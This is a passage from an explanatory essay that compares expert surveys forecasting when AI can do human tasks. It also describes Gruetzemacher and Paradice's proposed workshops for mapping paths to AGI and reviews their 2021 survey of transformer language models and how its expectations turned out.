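Karger and colleagues asked about the two steps separately, which the 2018 survey did not do. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Even if the rapid scenario came true by 2030, the economists still expected most US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 (55%, compared with 62% now). They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

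The experts also disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. A survey that covers only capability, like the 2018 one, therefore leaves out the larger disagreement.

### How later surveys compare

Later surveys of AI researchers used larger samples or more precise questions. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang et al., 2022) partly solved the problem of counting tasks by using those listed in O*NET, a US database of occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers.

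| Survey | When | Respondents | What AI must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Summer 2018 | 164 | 90% of human tasks as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| | | | 99% of human tasks, same standard | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly autumn 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | Summer 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 |
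| | October 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, same standard | 2047 |
| | | | Every occupation, same standard | 2116 |

The 2018 rows are for narrow systems. All respondents in 2018 gave years for fixed probabilities, while half of those in the later surveys gave probabilities for fixed years, which produces later dates. In Zhang's survey, respondents who answered in the 2018 format gave 2050 and the others gave 2070. The fairest comparison is therefore between 2043 in the 2018 survey and 2050 a year later. The remaining seven-year difference could easily come from the HLAI attendees or the slightly harder standard.

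From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues used almost the same questions both times, so wording can't explain the shift. The 2018 answers predate this shift, and the same people would probably give earlier dates today.

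The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations, which had appeared in 2016, was still about 70 years in 2023. Respondents had seen much more of what AI could do by then, but their answers remained inconsistent.

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to survey the same experts over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth wave, in which members updated a forecast they had first given in 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they change their minds, which the 2018 survey could not do because it was conducted only once.

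In the panel's first wave, experts gave an average figure of 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The institute first reported this as the scenario's probability, but the experts had estimated what share of panel members would later choose that scenario as the best match. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the difference.

### Three dates from one survey

People who cite the 2018 survey usually want a single date for human-level AI. The survey doesn't give one, so they have to choose a scenario, and their choices differ. Our World in Data used the scenario in which narrow systems can do 99% of tasks, because it judged this the closest match to the other surveys in its chart. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about a 2022 forecasting tournament, cited the survey as giving a 50% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2068, the median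 for the same scenario.

Neither choice is unreasonable, but Our World in Data compared the 2018 result with Zhang's, which used a 90% threshold. Using the 2018 survey's own 90% scenario would have given a date 25 years earlier.

AI Impacts took its date of 2074 from the 99% scenario for broadly capable systems, the hardest of the five. This choice affects its summary of the whole field, which reports that the dates for an even chance of human-level AI range from 2035 to 2074 across twelve surveys. The latest of those dates comes from this survey, as does the one date for a 10% chance, 2046, that AI Impacts singles out as later than the rest. If AI Impacts had used the 90% scenario for narrow systems, the same respondents would have been among the more optimistic groups on its list.

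## What else did Paradice and Gruetzemacher propose for anticipating AI?

The 2018 survey covered when AI would be able to do people's work, but not how it would get there. In two short papers from 2019, Paradice and Gruetzemacher proposed holding workshops with experts to map the possible paths to AGI. Neither paper contains a finished map. They later reviewed language models, a technology that already existed, and urged information-systems researchers to start using them. The review's broad expectations have held up well, but much of its practical advice is out of date.

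### The 2009 roadmap

In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) started from a workshop held at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, the only systematic attempt they knew of to map the way to human-level AI. Its organisers wanted a series of milestones along an agreed path. The 13 experts, all of whom worked mainly on human-level AI, agreed on very little because they tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research.

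Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, published the result, a chart of milestones. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of child development, from an infant's senses and movements to abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and from tools such as books. The seven milestones were:

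- learning to play a wide range of video games
- understanding stories and scenes
- learning in a preschool
- reading at grade-school level
- keeping up with a high-school class
- the "Wozniak test", in which a robot makes coffee in a house it has never seen
- Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires AI that could do most of the tasks people do for pay

The last of these is close to the "human tasks" of the 2018 survey.

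The chart shows no routes between the milestones, which was partly deliberate. Some researchers wanted to build perception and movement first and language later, while others wanted the reverse, so Adams and colleagues avoided an order that would favour one camp. Gruetzemacher and Paradice nevertheless thought that technology roadmapping, a method companies and industry groups use to plan research, had failed here. The organisers were disappointed too. One of them, Ben Goertzel, later compared AGI to a mountain peak with many ways up, where it is hard to tell which way is easiest until you reach the top.

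The chart also looked out of date by 2019. By Gruetzemacher and Paradice's count, progress in video games called 43.75% of it into question, and language models raised that to arguably over 50%. They warned that it would be extreme to treat such numbers as realistic indicators of progress towards human-level AI, but equally extreme to ignore them.

This caution is needed because the percentages seem to measure areas of a drawing. The video-game milestone takes up a lot of space because it covers games ranging from very simple to complex and three-dimensional. To pass it, a system must learn games its developers did not know about while building it, using only the picture, sound and score. AlphaStar, one of the systems behind the 2019 estimate, played only StarCraft II.

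Adams and colleagues had suggested a stricter way to judge progress. They listed 14 areas of human ability, such as memory, planning and social interaction. A system could claim "very substantial progress" if it did well on tasks covering half of these areas in several of the scenarios. This is a much stricter standard than half of the chart, and no AI system of 2019 came close to meeting it.

### A network instead of a road

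Two newer proposals were more detailed. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues described a simulated kindergarten in which a scripted teacher would train a machine through language. Brenden Lake and colleagues listed abilities a human-like machine would need, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought a map should include a diagram of how the parts depended on one another, which neither group drew.

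In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted scenario network mapping, a workshop method that Dennis List proposed in 2005. List's *Scenario Network Mapping* (2007) presents it as a new approach to scenario planning. Traditional scenario planning gives an organisation two to eight stories about the future. List's method typically uses 30 to 50 smaller scenarios, each part of a possible path, and joins them into a network.

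The network is a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows. In the AGI version, each node is a technology or a milestone, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps bring about the second. Participants build the graph from event trees. Each tree has one development as its trunk, the things that lead to it as roots, and its consequences as branches. Two trees join when a branch of one is also a root of the other.

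The method also relies on what List called the holonic principle, that every node is a whole made of smaller parts and is also part of something larger. If experts can't say how a poorly understood technology relates to the rest of the map, they can break it into components and connect those.

A very small map, invented here as an example, might look like this:

- cheap computing + large text collections → language models → learning a task from a few examples
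- records of past experience → long-term memory
- learning a task from a few examples + long-term memory → learning a whole job → AGI
- cheap computing + detailed brain scans → simulation of a whole brain → AGI

Both routes to AGI here need cheap computing, so a chip shortage would delay both. A failure to build long-term memory would block only the route through language models. The experts could break long-term memory down into deciding what to keep, finding it again and correcting errors in it. They could also add a milestone next to "learning a whole job", such as an AI system that completes a month's work in an unfamiliar office.

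Gruetzemacher and Paradice also considered fuzzy cognitive maps, in which the arrows have weights and a node can be partly active. If cheap computing has the value 0.5 and its arrow to language models has the weight 0.6, it contributes 0.3 to language models. A computer can trace such effects through the whole network, which it can't do with a plain scenario network. But the numbers measure strength of influence rather than dates, and Gruetzemacher rated the method's quantitative value as limited. For AGI, he and Paradice preferred scenario network mapping because of the holonic principle.

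### The four workshops

The proposed process needs at least 10 experts and ideally 15 to 20, since larger groups are slower and more chaotic. They work with sticky notes, coloured ribbon and a large empty wall. The four sessions add up to about 16 hours, which the plan fits into two long days:

1. **The present (about 3 hours).** Participants name the core technologies behind current AI, split into a group for each and list recent milestones. They vote with stickers for the most important milestones, build event trees around them and link the trees with ribbon.
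2. **Paths to the future (about 5 hours).** The experts describe different visions of how AGI might arrive. One group then works forward from current technology while another works backward from the visions. They merge duplicates and build an event tree for each technology.
3. **Connecting the two (about 5 hours).** Everyone revises the earlier work, links the trees and votes on what matters most. They look for gaps between paths and for nodes that need breaking down, and groups of three to five build new trees for these.
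4. **Milestones (about 3 hours).** After a final vote on the new trees, subgroups add a layer of milestones for each area of technology. The participants vote on these as well and remove the unpopular ones.

List's original sessions spend more time on an organisation's history, stakeholders and worldviews. Gruetzemacher and Paradice replaced most of that with discussion of technology. For larger groups, they suggest in their other mapping paper either an online Delphi study or a public wiki where researchers describe their AGI designs and link the components. Online Delphi studies have included up to 500 experts in one commercial scenario method.

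Working both forward from current systems and backward from a finished AGI is probably the most useful part of the design. People working forward tend to think of the next improvement, while people working backward have to ask what AGI would need. If the two sets of steps don't connect, the experts have found a problem none of them knows how to solve.

The voting seems weaker. It removes clutter, but it can also remove an idea that only one or two participants understand. Paradice's 1986 decision support system could test a manager's claim about cause and effect against past figures. No such data exist for technologies that nobody has built, so a wrong arrow will stay on the map if most participants believe it is correct.

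### What came of the maps

Gruetzemacher and Paradice report one trial, a development workshop with early-career AGI researchers, which they used to refine the process. A large majority of participants found it very valuable, but they rated the experience rather than the map. The paper's only diagram is a generic example, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice end by calling for a workshop with leading experts. In the abstract of his dissertation, Gruetzemacher reports a demonstration of his two new scenario methods, but no finished map of the paths to AGI.

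Even a complete map would not have given a date or a probability, because its arrows show only that one development may lead to another. A short path with one very hard step could take longer than a path with twenty easy ones. The map would also omit any route that no participant had thought of.

The survey has the opposite weakness, since it gives dates but not the paths leading to them. Gruetzemacher tried to combine the two in another method, judgmental distillation mapping, which handles 6 to 30 scenarios and produces probabilistic forecasts. Forecasters estimate when the nearest technologies will arrive, and a computer simulation follows the arrows from these to estimate when later ones will arrive. The method takes a lot of experts' time, and the arrows still depend on judgement.

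Some later projects have produced stories instead of networks. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an event where participants wrote a five-stage scenario ending in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and then revised it in groups of three. The Centre for Future Generations refined its scenarios in structured feedback sessions with outside experts. A story follows only one path, but it is easier to read than a network and, if it includes dated events, easier to compare with what later happens.

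AI may also reduce the work of drawing networks. Causal Map (2025) describes how an AI interviewer questions people, software picks out their claims about cause and effect, and a causal map combines the results. This could reach far more than 20 experts, but they would not hear each other's objections, which help expose blind spots in a workshop.

### The review of language models

Language models were one reason the 2009 chart looked dated. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2021) reviewed them for information-systems researchers in *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond*, which the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2022. The review covers language models built on the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017.

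Developers first pretrain such a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns to predict words. Google's BERT fills in gaps in a sentence, while OpenAI's GPT-3 predicts what comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because the missing word is the right answer. A user can then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 1,000 to 10,000 documents are often enough. In one of their examples, a researcher who wants to find hygiene problems in restaurants would first train a BERT model on many restaurant reviews, then fine-tune it to recognise reports of violations.

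These models were improving very quickly. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which humans scored 89.8, BERT scored 69.0. Less than six months later, Google's T5 scored 88.9, and several models later passed the human score.

Paradice and Gruetzemacher then checked whether leading journals in their own discipline had adopted the newer methods. In September 2020 they searched *Information Systems Research*, the *Journal of Management Information Systems* and *MIS Quarterly* for papers from 2016 onwards that used text mining or related methods as part of a model. They found 55. None used a transformer model, a fine-tuned pretrained model or contextual word representations, which encode a word like "bank" differently depending on the sentence. One paper cited BERT, but only as an idea for future work.

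The absence of BERT is weak evidence about the discipline, because the model was less than two years old and journal papers can take that long to appear. Only four papers cited word2vec or GloVe, simpler neural methods from 2013 and 2014, which is stronger evidence. But the search left out other outlets, such as the journal *Decision Support Systems*, where Gruetzemacher and Paradice had seen even more text-mining papers.

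Text analysis is often only the first step of a study in this field. A researcher may use software to label reviews as positive or negative, then use the labels in a regression that predicts sales. Errors in the labels can bias the regression, so a more accurate model might change the study's conclusion. In an appendix, Gruetzemacher and Paradice go through all 55 papers and suggest whether and how each could have benefited from the newer methods.

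### How its expectations turned out

Besides better labels, Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought people would be able to ask questions of an organisation's entire document archive, and that computer interfaces controlled by ordinary language could soon become practical and widespread. Assistants like Siri did not meet their definition because they did too little to help people do valuable work. Gruetzemacher and Paradice expected AI to help white-collar workers before it replaced them.

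Paradice and Gruetzemacher wrote that children who had grown up with Siri and Alexa would expect similar help at work when they entered the workforce in the coming decades. Language interfaces arrived sooner than this wording suggests. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the year after the preprint, and people already in the workforce, including the children's parents, got this help first.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice based their case for question answering partly on an AI system that had scored 83 on a 12th-grade science exam. They argued that a school graduate with that score could probably answer many of the questions that come up in a business. This was a bold inference, since an exam doesn't contain outdated drafts or contradictory documents. Companies now commonly use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The review mentions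 an early version from Facebook. Such systems are useful, but they can still give confident answers that the documents don't support.

Researchers have also gone beyond labelling text. Causal Map's process uses AI to conduct interviews as well as to analyse them. *Human Interactions with Artificial Intelligences* describes how the organisers of a 2025 research meeting in North Carolina, which involved about 450 people, used AI tools to make sense of the participants' brainstorming. Neither example shows how information-systems researchers have changed their methods. Repeating the 55-paper search would be a good way to find out.

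The evidence so far mostly fits the expectation that AI would help white-collar workers before replacing them. Innovative Human Capital's *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* summarises an AI tool's interviews with 1,250 professionals. Of the 1,000 from the general workforce, 86% reported that AI saved them time. People may misjudge how much time they save, and their employers may later decide that they need fewer staff. But AI has had little effect on overall employment so far, so help seems more common than replacement. The prediction is also hard to refute, because the review gives no date for replacement.

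The practical advice has become outdated faster. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommended fine-tuning models such as BERT and T5, which researchers could do with free online tools from Google. Most users now describe the task to a general-purpose model, perhaps with a few examples, instead of training one. Recommending this "few-shot" approach in 2021 would have been poor advice for many tasks. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, far below the fine-tuned T5. The review has a short section on the approach, but treats it mainly as a route to new kinds of interface rather than as a substitute for fine-tuning.

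Some technical details are also out of date. The review suggests special models for longer documents because BERT could process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, but current models can process whole books. It also recommends different types of model for classifying and writing text, though one general model can now do both well. Fine-tuning a small model still makes sense for someone who has to label millions of messages cheaply or can't send them to an outside company.

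Their advice on research standards holds up better. Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted researchers to compare any new text-analysis method with a widely used language model. They also told journal reviewers to be wary of papers that claim a new method when the good results may come from new training data. The same wariness is reasonable today when a paper's main contribution is a prompt.
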